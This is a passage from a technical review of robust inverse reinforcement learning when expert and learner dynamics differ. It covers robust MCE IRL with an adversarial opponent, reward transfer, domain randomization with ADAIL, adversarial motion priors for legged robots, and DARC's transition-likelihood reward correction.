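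The method is less dependable when the expert fails often. Suppose the expert's $a_1$ fails 40 per cent of the time and $\alpha=0.6$. The good solution, $\pi(a_1)=1$, still exists, but the opponent reacts to the current $\theta$. If $\theta$ gives $s_2$ a higher reward than $s_1$, the opponent pushes toward $s_1$. If the player then chooses $a_1$ one third of the time, the player and opponent together enter $s_1$ with probability $0.4+0.6\times\tfrac13=0.6$, the same as the expert. The gradient is zero and training stops. Acting alone, the player earns −3, compared with 1.8 for standard MCE IRL.

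So the robust problem can have two solutions even if the expert's behaviour can be reproduced exactly. In this example, the second solution appears when the expert fails more than a third of the time. Viano and colleagues' proof assumes an opponent that heads for whichever state the expert visited less, but the algorithm doesn't enforce this. If $\theta$ starts at zero, both actions are equally harmful and the outcome depends on the order in which the program lists them. It is safer to start from the reward that standard MCE IRL finds, which here ranks $s_1$ above $s_2$ and leads to the good solution. This doesn't work if the expert's best action fails more than half the time, because standard MCE IRL then also ranks the states in the wrong order.

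### Why the general guarantee is weaker

For the policy $\pi_{\mathrm{pl}}$ that the robust algorithm returns, and the policy $\pi_1$ that MCE IRL would return without a mismatch, Theorem 3 gives

$$\big|V_L^{\pi_1}-V_L^{\pi_{\mathrm{pl}}}\big|\;\le\;\frac{|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big\{\gamma\, d_{\mathrm{dyn}}(T_L,T_E)+2(1-\alpha)\Big\}.$$

The first part of the bound is the Theorem 1 bound for standard MCE IRL. The second part comes from removing the opponent. The learner and opponent together match the expert and therefore get the same return. Removing the opponent changes the action probabilities in each state by at most $2(1-\alpha)$ in total, which can change the return by at most $2(1-\alpha)|R|_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. In the three-state example with $\alpha=0.9$, the bound is 38, compared with 18 for the standard method, although the robust method loses no return.

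The proof uses only the size of the change, not its direction. In the intended case, the opponent lowers the return, so removing it raises the return. But the bound also has to cover cases where the opponent accidentally helps, such as the bad solution above, where removing it lowers the return from 1.8 to −3. This argument can't give a better general bound without assumptions that exclude these cases.

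Viano and colleagues also treat the case in which no exact match exists. Their Theorem 9 contains terms that an opponent can reduce, provided that the worst dynamics $T^*$ which the adversary would choose lie closer to $T_E$ than $T_L$ does. The bound is smallest at

$$1-\alpha=\tfrac14\big[d_{\mathrm{dyn}}(T_E,T_L)-d_{\mathrm{dyn}}(T^*,T_E)\big],$$

or at no opponent if this is negative. The calculation treats the difference between the expert's and the player's policies as fixed, although it depends on $\alpha$ as well. Even in the best case, where $T^*$ equals $T_E$, the gain is tiny. For $d_{\mathrm{dyn}}=0.2$, $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the terms that involve $\alpha$ or the mismatch fall from 36 to 35.6, and no two returns can differ by more than 20 anyway. The theory therefore gives little reason to prefer the robust method, and the case for it depends on the example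 and the experiments.

### The experiments

Viano and colleagues used five grid environments in which the agent moves one cell at a time in four directions. Four of them, the gridworlds, have a separate reward for each cell. In the fifth, Objectworld, the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. It is −2 within three cells of a blue object, 0 if a green object is also within two cells, and −1 elsewhere. The researchers represented the learned reward in Objectworld with a neural network.

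They created the mismatch with noise. With probability $\epsilon$, the chosen move fails and the agent lands on a random cell anywhere in the grid. The expert's noise $\epsilon_E$ was 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2, and the learner's noise $\epsilon_L$ was 0, 0.05 or 0.1, giving 15 combinations. The distance between the two environments is almost exactly $2|\epsilon_L-\epsilon_E|$. They ran the robust algorithm with $\alpha$ at 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 and compared it with standard MCE IRL and with a policy optimal for the true reward.

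As the expert became noisier than the learner, the return of standard MCE IRL fell steadily, while the robust method's return stayed fairly level and close to that of the optimal policy. At low expert noise, the robust method did slightly worse than the standard one in some plots, which Viano and colleagues attribute to the excessive caution typical of robust training. They also report a clear advantage for the robust method in a gridworld where the reward has only three weights, two for different kinds of danger and one for a penalty at each step. This case is closer to practice, where an engineer rarely has a separate reward for every state.

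The main plots show the robust method only at its best-performing $\alpha$. The researchers identified that value using the true reward, which an IRL user doesn't know. The robust method also had four attempts, compared with one for the standard method. The curves for every $\alpha$, shown in an appendix, are a better guide to what a user can expect.

If the learner has no noise, the opponent can push the agent one cell at a time, but it also can't reproduce the expert's random jumps across the grid. The method helped anyway, which suggests that an approximate model of the expert's accidents is enough. The result may also depend on the kind of noise. Random jumps hurt the expert on average and carry no information about its goals, so it is right to attribute them to an opponent. That would have been wrong if the two environments had differed in a way that led the expert to choose a different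 route, a case that none of the gridworld tests covers.

### Choosing $\alpha$

The rule that Viano and colleagues recommend is

$$1-\alpha\;\approx\;\frac{d_{\mathrm{dyn}}(T_L,\hat T_E)}{2},$$

where $\hat T_E$ is a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics. In the grids this means an opponent about as strong as the difference in noise. They checked the rule with the learner's noise fixed at 0.05. Standard MCE IRL lost return as soon as the expert's noise moved above 0.05. With $\alpha=0.95$ the decline began only after an expert noise of 0.10, and with $\alpha=0.9$ only after 0.15, which are the points where the rule predicts that the opponent becomes too weak.

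If the opponent is too weak, the learner still copies the remaining failures, and its loss grows linearly with the mismatch. An opponent that is too strong lowers returns somewhat everywhere. At expert noise levels that both settings covered, the weaker opponent ($\alpha=0.95$) gave better returns than the stronger one ($\alpha=0.9$). Viano and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, so a somewhat stronger opponent is the safer choice when the right strength is uncertain. Estimates of $d_{\mathrm{dyn}}$ from a few logged transitions tend to be too high, so relying on them also favors a stronger opponent.

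When the expert's environment was less noisy than the learner's, all methods generally did well, including standard MCE IRL. The opponent is only useful if the expert had worse equipment, but $d_{\mathrm{dyn}}$ doesn't show whose equipment was worse, so the rule can lead to using an opponent where none is needed. In the parking example with the two gearboxes, the distance is 2, so the rule gives $\alpha=0$ and the opponent makes every decision, even though standard MCE IRL solves the problem without one. The engineer would do better to ask how much more often the expert's intended movements failed than the learner's would, in the states that matter for the task.

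An engineer can check $\alpha$ during training without knowing the true reward. In the three-state example, the correct $\alpha$ is the lowest one at which the player and opponent together can still match the expert. At any lower value, a gap in occupancy remains however long training runs. An engineer could therefore lower $\alpha$ from 1 in small steps and stop when such a gap appears. Viano and colleagues did not test this procedure, and it assumes that the expert visited bad states by accident. Confirming that assumption takes outside knowledge of the expert's equipment as well as the recorded states, and this knowledge enters the algorithm through $\alpha$.

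### Learning the reward in a guessed environment

There is a simpler alternative. The engineer could guess an environment $T_{\mathrm{train}}$ that resembles the expert's, run MCE IRL there, and then plan with the learned reward under $T_L$. Viano and colleagues call this reward transfer and reject it, for two reasons. It needs access to several candidate environments, and the rewards learned in different candidates can't be ranked, because nobody knows which candidate is closest to $T_E$. Their Theorem 6 bounds the loss by

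$$\frac{|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big\{\gamma\, d_{\mathrm{dyn}}(T_L,T_E)+\frac{2\kappa}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{dyn}}(T_{\mathrm{train}},T_L)}+\gamma\, d_{\mathrm{dyn}}(T_{\mathrm{train}},T_L)+d_{\mathrm{pol}}\Big\},$$

where $\kappa$ is the constant from the bound for soft-optimal experts, now computed for the learned reward, and $d_{\mathrm{pol}}$ measures how far the final policy departs from the soft-optimal one. Even if the guess is perfect, so that $T_{\mathrm{train}}=T_E$, the bound for a distance of 0.2, $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1 is about 1,140.

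Reward transfer can do well even when its bound is useless, as it does in the three-state example. If the engineer guesses the expert's failure rate correctly, MCE IRL in the guessed environment learns that the expert always chose $a_1$, and the loss under $T_L$ goes to zero. If the engineer guesses 5 per cent when the truth is 10, the soft-optimal policy for the transferred reward loses 0.82, slightly less than the 0.95 that the robust method loses at $\alpha=0.95$. The two methods are nearly equivalent in this example because an opponent that plays $a_2$ with probability 0.05 creates the environment in which $a_1$ fails 5 per cent of the time.

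Reward transfer requires a complete guess about which actions fail, in which states and with what result, whereas the robust method requires only one number, because the opponent places the failures where they most reduce the return under the current reward. This is convenient if little is known about the expert's machine. If the engineer has a decent model of it, perhaps from the manufacturer's specifications, running MCE IRL in that model uses more of the available information. The robust algorithm can then cover the model's remaining error, as Viano and colleagues suggest for methods that estimate the expert's dynamics.

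### Continuous environments

Dynamic programming requires a list of states, so Viano and colleagues built a second version, robust relative entropy IRL, that works with sampled trajectories.

1. Collect trajectories with a sampling policy, which at first acts at random.
2. Average the features of the states along each trajectory.
3. Weight each trajectory by the exponential of its reward under $\theta$, and adjust $\theta$ until the weighted average of the features agrees with the expert's.
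4. Train the player and the opponent against each other on the new reward, using policy gradients.
5. Use the mixture $\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_{\mathrm{op}}$ as the next sampling policy, and repeat.

The weights printed in step 3 don't correct for how likely the sampling policy was to choose each trajectory's actions. Once the sampled trajectories match the expert's features, a reward of zero satisfies the equation, and further updates pull $\theta$ back toward zero. Dividing each weight by the sampling policy's probability of choosing those actions removes this effect.

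The test environment is a plane that the agent has to cross while avoiding the centre, where the reward is lowest. With probability $\epsilon$ the environment ignores the agent's action and moves it 0.1 toward the centre. The robust version did better than ordinary relative entropy IRL over the same range of noise levels, averaged over five runs. The test is favourable because the true reward is a weighted sum of exactly the seven features the learner had, and because the opponent does the most harm by moving the agent toward the centre, as the noise does.

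For simulated robots, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*, combined the opponent with GAIfO, the adversarial method that compares transitions. The task is reversed, with the expert acting in the real environment and the learner training in a flawed simulator. The learner is scored by its return in the expert's environment, where it can't practise. They define the uncertainty set from the start as the dynamics an opponent with the learner's own actions can produce, so the inequality becomes an equality and the algorithm solves the stated problem.

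Viano and colleagues had the expert act under the default physics of the MuJoCo simulator and trained the learner with a different mass or joint friction. With a suitable opponent strength, the robust policies did better in the expert's environment than policies trained with plain GAIfO. They acknowledge that choosing the strength requires some access to the deployment environment. They did not test whether the method helps a learner that stays in its own environment.

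The equality also limits which dynamics the set can contain. Every member gives the simulator's own outcome a probability of at least $\alpha$, but the theory requires $\alpha$ to be small enough for the set to contain the real dynamics. If both environments are deterministic, as these simulated robots are, and a heavier robot ends up in a slightly different state after the same command, the real dynamics give the simulator's outcome zero probability, so no $\alpha$ above zero meets the requirement. The improvement is evidence that training with interference makes policies more robust, but the guarantee doesn't explain why they improved.

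### Stronger opponents and other sets

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, studied ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward and raise a related doubt about opponents that add their actions to the agent's. Such an opponent can't imitate large changes in mass or friction. It is also predictable. For instance, a robot that learns to walk east against an opponent that always blows wind from the north learns to lean north, and may fall when the wind stops. The same risk applies in robust IRL, where the player always ends up acting without the opponent.

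Their remedy is to train a population of opponents and draw one at random for each episode. The robot can't lean in advance against all of them, so it has to learn to walk carefully. Training against a population improved robustness to changed mass and friction on all three simulated robots they tested, while a single opponent didn't do so consistently. They expected the benefit to level off as the population grows, because each opponent gets less training. Robust IRL could also use a population, but the player and all the opponents together would have to match the expert, and it isn't obvious how to divide the expert's accidents among them.

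*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) reports that training against an opponent often oscillates and gives only narrow, local robustness. Much recent work on robust reinforcement learning instead defines a set of dynamics by a statistical distance and computes the worst case within it, which is more principled but takes a lot of computation to do exactly. *DR-SAC* (2025) does this for reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, using all dynamics within a given KL divergence of the nominal ones. The inner part of robust MCE IRL is the same kind of problem, so DR-SAC could in principle replace the game in step 4. The usual KL set excludes outcomes that the nominal dynamics never produce, so DR-SAC would need a simulator with some noise.

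The shape of the set matters too. Viano and colleagues' set is rectangular, meaning the worst case can differ freely from one state and action to the next. Rectangularity makes dynamic programming possible, but it also admits implausible environments, such as a road that is slippery only when the car turns left. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) builds known structure of the transitions into the set to avoid some of this pessimism. For a car with worn tyres, this would mean a single uncertain grip value that applies everywhere.

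These methods assume a known reward. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) brings the worst-case idea back to imitation from logged data. It starts with a model that already contains a family of policies, indexed by a vector $z$, and looks for the one that stays closest to the expert's policy in the states that the expert would visit under the worst dynamics in the set:

$$\min_z\;\max_{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_T^{\pi_E}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_z(\cdot|s),\pi_E(\cdot|s))\big].$$

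Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two policies' action choices. The set contains all dynamics within a fixed total variation distance (half the L1 distance) of the dynamics under which the expert was recorded. The method protects a learner that reaches unfamiliar states because its environment has shifted. But it still trains the learner to match the expert's action in each state, which is the wrong target if the two gearboxes differ.

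## Randomizing the simulator while the reward is being learned

Robust MCE IRL trains the learner against an opponent that interferes where it does the most harm. An engineer with an adjustable simulator and a rough idea of which physical quantities are uncertain can instead use dynamics randomization, varying the mass of the car or the friction of the road directly. Robotics researchers commonly do this when the reward is known. When the reward is unknown and the demonstrations come from a single environment, the randomized episodes also train the discriminator, which changes the reward it produces.

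### How the physics gets into the reward

Suppose an expert always brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, while the learner drives on a wet road that allows only 4. A discriminator that sees two successive speeds can always tell the learner's stops from the expert's, however well the learner drives. Each stop earns a very low reward, so the learner does better by not braking. Lu and Tompson (2020), in *ADAIL*, describe this as the reason adversarial imitation fails across dynamics.

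A learned reward can also depend on the training dynamics when the expert and the learner share an environment during training. Fu and colleagues' transfer experiments with AIRL are the usual baseline for this problem. They learned a reward in one environment, then used it to train a new policy in another. In random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only reward gave optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities, while a reward that also depended on actions did little better than random behaviour. In a small maze, they moved the wall to block the old route, and the agent reliably reached the goal only with the state-only reward.

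The hardest test used the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. After learning the reward, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of its front legs, so it had to turn around and crawl on its hind legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, moved directly to the disabled Ant, scored −58.8.

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated the Ant test and reports a return of 175.5 with AIRL's state-only reward, against 432.7 with the true one. The returns differ between the two experiments, but AIRL earned 41 per cent of the achievable return in both. The true reward penalizes large torques, which a state-only reward can't express, and the retrained Ant moved so aggressively that it sometimes flipped over. The paper's own method, EAIRL, learns a reward that depends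 on states and actions, and it earned 348.4.

This result is consistent with Fu and colleagues' proof that a reward valid under all dynamics must depend only on the state, because the proof covers every possible change of dynamics and the experiment tested only one. A state-action reward can contain a penalty on large torques, which means the same thing for both Ants, or a preference for "lever up", which is wrong in the car with the other gearbox. Demonstrations from one environment don't determine which it contains.

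Later researchers had trouble getting AIRL to work. *f-IRL* (2020) reports that AIRL reached 19 per cent of the expert's return on HalfCheetah and at most 1 per cent on three other robots, even after extensive tuning and with no change of dynamics. The reward learned by f-IRL earned 141.1 on the disabled Ant. The paper also lists 130.3 for AIRL, which is the same as Fu and colleagues' figure, and −29.9 for GAIL, which is their result for the maze, not the Ant. *oIRL* (2020) reports −11.6 for AIRL on an Ant with legs twice as long.

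Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) make AIRL's updates too noisy for learning a reward. These algorithms need less practice because they reuse data from older policies, but the reuse adds the noise. Zhang and colleagues instead learn the reward with PPO, which uses only fresh data, and then train the new policy with SAC. In five transfers, including the disabled Ant and one with doubled legs, this came close to training on the true reward, while AIRL with SAC did poorly. It's an easy change for anyone using AIRL to try.

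Their theory is less convincing. They claim that the reward is determined up to a constant if the matrix $P - I$ has rank $|S|-1$, where $P$ contains the state-to-state probabilities under the optimal policy, and they show that large random matrices almost always meet this condition. But $P$ could also meet it if every action had the same effect, in which case the expert's behaviour would carry no information about the reward.

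### An average in place of a worst case

Let $c$ stand for the simulator's adjustable parameters, $p(c)$ for the distribution from which the engineer draws them, and $T_c$ for the resulting dynamics. The standard objective, which *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) states for a known reward, is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi,T_c}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big].$$

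The program draws a new $c$ at the start of each episode and otherwise leaves the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged. Worst-case training replaces the outer average with a minimum. Suppose a careful policy earns 8 in each of ten simulators, while a fast one earns 10 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth. Training on the average would select the fast policy, 9 to 8, while worst-case training would select the careful one, 8 to 0.

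Training a policy to maximize average return can also improve it on part of the randomized range at the expense of the rest. Vinitsky and colleagues randomized mass and friction for a Hopper, a one-legged robot, and its average return over the randomized range rose from 1,182 to 2,662. With HalfCheetah, the same procedure lowered the return from 5,659 to 3,864, even though they tested the policy on the range it had trained on. The policy had become good at very low friction and worse elsewhere. When they moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, randomization gave the most robust policy of the methods they compared. These experiments used the true reward, so none of the loss came from reward learning.

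### What pooling does to the reward

The simplest way to randomize during reward learning is to run GAIL or AIRL as usual, change the simulator between episodes, and pool all the learner's data for the discriminator. For a fixed policy, a discriminator on states converges to the log-ratio between the expert's occupancy and the learner's occupancy averaged over the simulators. The table gives an example for one state and two equally common simulators.

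| | Simulator A | Simulator B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's frequency | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learner's frequency | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Log-ratio | 0 | 1.61 | 0.51 |

The learner already matches the expert in simulator A, but the pooled reward still gives it $\ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51$ for this state and $\ln(0.5/0.7) = -0.34$ for all other states together. The learner in simulator A therefore gains by visiting the state more often than the expert did. In simulator B, where the learner needs the largest reward for visiting the state, it gets less than a third of what it should.

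If the physics of simulator B keeps the frequency at 0.1, training can settle at 0.9 in simulator A. The pooled frequency is then 0.5, the same as the expert's, so the discriminator cannot distinguish the learner from the expert, even though the learner matches the expert in neither simulator.

Giving the discriminator $c$ as an input doesn't solve this by itself. All the expert's data come from a single environment and so have the same value of $c$, which the discriminator could use to distinguish them from learner data from any other simulator. Pairing the expert's states with every value of $c$ would instead give the correct log-ratios, 0 and 1.61. But if the physics of simulator B keeps the learner's frequency at 0.1, the log-ratio there stays at 1.61, and the reward keeps pushing the learner toward a frequency it can't reach.

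These difficulties arise because randomization adds learner data but no expert data, so it doesn't reduce the ambiguity about what the expert wanted. Removing that ambiguity takes demonstrations from several environments, which *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) collects. Randomization can produce a policy that works under many dynamics, provided that the reward stays meaningful in all of them.

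This suggests that an engineer who can set the simulator close to the expert's environment would be safer learning a state-only reward there, freezing it, and randomizing only while training the final policy. That removes the pooling problem, though the weaknesses of AIRL's transferred rewards remain. If AIRL's split reward $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ is learned inside the randomized loop, $h$ should depend on $c$. Fu and colleagues prove that $h$ converges to the optimal value function, and that function differs between simulators. If $h$ can't vary with $c$, $g$ has to absorb some of the difference.

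### ADAIL, step by step

Lu and Tompson's method applies when the reward must be learned across all the simulators at once. It extends GAIL with a policy that takes $c$ as an input, a network that infers $c$ from the learner's experience, and a discriminator whose features are meant to contain no information about $c$. It assumes that the engineer knows the true parameters during training, as is normal in a simulator. Each round has six steps.

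1. The program draws $c$ from $p(c)$ and builds the corresponding simulator.
2. The learner collects trajectories there with its policy $\pi(a|s,c)$, and the program draws some of the expert's trajectories.
3. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ trains to separate the two sets of state-action pairs.
4. An extra output of the discriminator, $D^R(c|s,a)$, trains to predict $c$ from the learner's data, while the layer it shares with $D$ trains to make that prediction fail.
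5. The inference network $Q(c|s,a,s')$ trains to predict $c$ from single transitions.
6. The policy improves with PPO on the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, where $D$ is high for pairs that look like the expert's.

Step 4 uses a gradient reversal layer, a technique from image recognition. The layer passes its input on unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation. Training therefore makes the output above the layer better at predicting $c$, while changing the layers below it to make that prediction worse. If this succeeds, the shared features carry no information about the simulator, so the part of the network that separates expert from learner can't use the physics to tell them apart.

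(Anyone implementing the printed listing should treat the discriminator update in step 3 as a descent step. As an ascent step it would make $D$ high for the learner's data, and the policy would earn its reward for failing to look like the expert.)

During training the policy receives the true parameters $c$. Afterwards these are unavailable, so it receives the inference network's estimate. The network is trained to predict the true values with a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so that a few bad predictions don't dominate. Lu and Tompson found that one transition was enough to estimate $c$ in their environments. That won't hold everywhere, since a car that is coasting gives no information about how well its brakes work. A network with memory could update its estimate when the car brakes and keep it afterwards.

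A second version needs no labels for $c$. An encoder compresses each transition into a short code, and a decoder predicts the next state from the state, the action and the code. To keep the encoder from copying the next state into the code, an additional loss pulls together codes from the same trajectory and pushes apart codes from different trajectories. This version has no gradient reversal because, without labels, $D^R$ has nothing to predict. Lu and Tompson tested the label-free version only as a proof of concept, on HalfCheetah with varying friction.

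### What ADAIL achieved

In all four tasks, the learner had 16 demonstrations from one source environment. The program drew the parameters uniformly from these ranges:

| Task | Horizontal gravity | Friction | Other | Source environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | – | – | Force, −1 to 1 | Force 1 |
| Hopper | −1 to 1 | 1.5 to 2.5 | – | Gravity 0, friction 2 |
| HalfCheetah | −3 to 3 | 0 to 2 | – | Gravity 0, friction 0.5 |
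| Ant | −5 to 5 | 0 to 4 | – | Gravity 0, friction 1 |

CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, poses the same problem as the parking example. A negative force makes the cart move the opposite way for the same command, so copying the expert's actions makes the pole fall. GAIL with plain randomization failed whenever the force was negative. ADAIL did equally well with forces in either direction, but it failed in both directions when Lu and Tompson gave the policy random values of $c$.

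That comparison doesn't show that ADAIL learned a better reward. The GAIL baseline's policy doesn't receive $c$ and can't infer which way the next push will go from the position and speed of the cart and pole, so it couldn't balance the pole in both cases whatever its reward. A fairer baseline would have given GAIL's policy $c$ too. None of the baselines used a state-only discriminator, which would have excluded the misleading actions from its input.

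Lu and Tompson isolated the effect of gradient reversal on Hopper. GAIL with randomization averaged 2,160 without it and 2,454 with it, a 14 per cent improvement. The reported spreads, 612 and 431, are both larger than the difference, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain.

The larger comparison covers HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and reports results as heatmaps over the two parameters, with 10 episodes per cell. Besides randomized GAIL, the baselines were the PPO expert that produced the demonstrations and a policy trained with the true reward and true parameters, which gives a rough upper limit. On HalfCheetah, the expert did badly when the dynamics changed. Randomized GAIL generalized to some extent but did worse than the expert even in the source environment, which is consistent with the pooling problem. ADAIL matched the expert in the source environment and kept working under other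 dynamics. It got more reward than the expert had where the physics made running easier, at a friction of about 1.2 and a gravity of about 2.

Lu and Tompson also removed a block of 5 by 5 parameter settings from HalfCheetah's training, including the environment in which the expert had acted. This test comes closest to the case where a simulator can't reproduce the expert's dynamics. Given the true parameters, the policy did somewhat worse inside the block but still largely worked. The inference network's error rose there, and the policy that relied on its estimates performed worse. The block lay within the ranges in the table, so the test doesn't show how ADAIL handles values outside them.

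ADAIL produces a policy and an inference network. Its discriminator has the same form as GAIL's, so it doesn't provide a reward that one could reuse on a robot outside the simulated family.

### When the features lose the task

Lu and Tompson assume that the features that describe behaviour and those that reveal the dynamics are only loosely connected. The two-simulator example shows how this assumption can fail. If the state in the table is the goal, the learner reaches it five times as often in simulator A as in simulator B. Guessing "A" at the goal and "B" everywhere else is then right 70 per cent of the time, although the goal looks the same in both. Gradient reversal therefore pushes the shared layer to make the goal indistinguishable from other states. If it succeeds completely, the discriminator can't reward reaching the goal.

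The conflict fades if the learner comes to reach the goal equally often in both simulators, but persists if one of them is harder. An engineer can check for the conflict by training a separate classifier to predict $c$ from the current state alone. If the classifier succeeds mainly because some simulators let the learner get further, removing the information about $c$ will also remove information about progress. Training the discriminator on simulators of similar difficulty or weakening the reversed gradient would reduce the problem. Lu and Tompson report neither experiment.

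### Choosing the parameters and their range

The review *Learning-based legged locomotion* (2024) explains that randomization assumes a policy that copes with sufficiently diverse simulators is more likely to cope with the unseen real world. A wider range for a parameter is more likely to contain its true value, but each parameter the engineer adds makes it less likely that every range does. If each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, and these chances are independent, ten ranges will all contain their true values only 35 per cent of the time.

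Randomizing the simulator can lower the return during training even when the ranges are narrow. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a quadrotor that balances a pendulum, with its mass, inertia and motor response times each scaled by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1. The randomized policy learned more cautiously and earned 398 during training, 7 per cent less than the 428 earned by a policy trained with fixed parameters. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the randomized policy earned 643, 46 per cent more than the fixed policy's 440. Both policies were trained with a known reward.

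Randomizing more parameters over wider ranges makes the task harder and may leave the policy worse than it needs to be. *Continual Domain Randomization* (2024) starts from a policy trained without randomization, then varies a few parameters at a time while guarding against forgetting what earlier rounds taught. In reaching and grasping tasks on a real robot, this matched or beat randomizing everything at once. Another option, mentioned in the summary of robotics practice in *AgentRobustBench* (2026), is to widen the range as the policy improves or adjust it using data from the real machine. During reward learning, every change of range changes the learner's pooled occupancy, so the discriminator has to adapt each time.

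The policy should usually take the parameters as input or be able to infer them. If half of the simulators in the parking example have the other gearbox, a policy that can't tell them apart parks at most half the time, while one that is given the gearbox always parks. Lu and Tompson also found that policies with explicit access to the parameters did better than policies that had to infer them implicitly. When the best action is nearly the same across the range, as with small changes in mass, a policy without this input may be good enough and is simpler to deploy.

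The discriminator, however, should get as little information about the physics as the task allows. *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning* (2024) divides the inputs this way for a simulated legged robot. The policy receives a summary of the terrain and an 8-number summary of 42 quantities available only in the simulator, while the discriminator receives only transitions between states. These transitions still depend partly on the physics, as in the braking example, so positions and postures are safer inputs than speeds if they are enough to describe the task.

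### Walking robots

The clearest evidence on real machines comes from legged robots that learn to move naturally. The discriminator compares the robot's movements with reference recordings, often motion capture of animals, and supplies a "style" reward. Engineers usually add a hand-written reward for the task, such as following a commanded speed.

*Learning Robust, Agile, Natural Legged Locomotion Skills in the Wild* (2023) trained such a policy while varying the robot's mass, motor gain and friction, and ran it directly on a real robot. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) extended the idea to several gaits, again varying hardware, control and environment parameters. Training used 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and took about seven hours on one consumer graphics card. The researchers tested the policy in two other physics simulators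 and on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot.

These results show that adversarial training and randomization can work together in practice, but they are weaker evidence about recovering a reward. Here an engineer writes the task reward by hand, so a robot with a distorted style reward is still rewarded for walking in the right direction. In IRL proper, the discriminator supplies the whole reward, so the same distortion could change the task the robot learns.

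### A real environment outside the range

No choice of randomization range helps if the simulator lacks the relevant effect. Varying mass and friction won't prepare a robot for a loose gear, and an inference network trained without one will attribute its effects to the parameters it does estimate. The policy then acts on the wrong estimate as if it were correct. Lu and Tompson's held-out block shows a mild form of this problem, with errors that grew even at values between those used in training.

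An engineer can test for the problem before deployment by recording a few transitions on the real machine, inferring $c$ from them, and simulating the same actions with that value. If the simulated next states differ from the recorded ones by more than the sensor noise, the real machine probably lies outside the simulated family. Estimates of $c$ that vary widely between transitions are another warning, since a robot's mass doesn't change as it walks.

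The remedy is then to correct the simulator with real data. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) does this for legged robots by adapting the policy in a model of the dynamics learned from data, instead of drawing parameters from fixed ranges. It leaves safe data collection for future work, because the movements that reveal most about a robot's dynamics can also damage the robot.

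## Correcting the reward with transition-likelihood ratios

An engineer who has recorded transitions from both a simulator and a real machine can also leave the simulator unchanged and correct the reward. The reward for each simulated transition then includes an extra term that depends on the transition-likelihood ratio, which is the transition's probability on the real machine divided by its probability in the simulator. The idea comes from off-dynamics reinforcement learning, where the reward is known and an agent trains in one environment (the source) to act in another (the target). Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) derived the extra term in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* and called their method DARC. Researchers then adapted the method to IRL.

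### Matching trajectories across two environments

Suppose that in the target environment we want trajectories $\tau$ whose probability grows exponentially with their total reward:

$$p(\tau)\;\propto\;P_0(s_0)\prod_t T_{\text{target}}(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,\exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The agent practises in the source, so it can only produce trajectories with the distribution

$$q(\tau)=P_0(s_0)\prod_t T_{\text{source}}(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t|s_t).$$

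DARC chooses the policy that minimizes the KL divergence from $q$ to $p$. The starting distribution cancels, and the normalizing constant $c$ of $p$ doesn't depend on the policy, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\,\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t|s_t)+\Delta r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]+c,$$

$$\Delta r(s,a,s')=\log T_{\text{target}}(s'|s,a)-\log T_{\text{source}}(s'|s,a).$$

The first two terms are the usual reward plus entropy bonus, so the agent runs ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning in the source with $\Delta r$ added to the reward. If a transition has probability 0.2 in the target and 0.8 in the source, the correction is $\ln(0.2/0.8)=\ln 0.25=-1.39$. A transition that is more likely in the target gets a positive correction. But the average correction over next states drawn from the source is $-\mathrm{KL}(T_{\text{source}}\|T_{\text{target}})$, which is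 never positive. Any action that behaves differently in the two environments therefore lowers the reward on average, and the agent avoids it if it has another way to do the task. In a gridworld with a wall only in the target, the corrected reward made the agent walk around the wall's location even while practicing in the source, where nothing blocked it.

### Estimating the ratio with two classifiers

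DARC doesn't need a model of either environment. One classifier sees $(s,a,s')$ and predicts whether the transition came from the target or the source. Another makes the same prediction from $(s,a)$ alone. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a transition came from the target equal the transition-likelihood ratio times the odds for the state-action pair. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

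$$\Delta r(s,a,s')=\log\frac{p(\text{target}|s,a,s')}{p(\text{source}|s,a,s')}-\log\frac{p(\text{target}|s,a)}{p(\text{source}|s,a)}.$$

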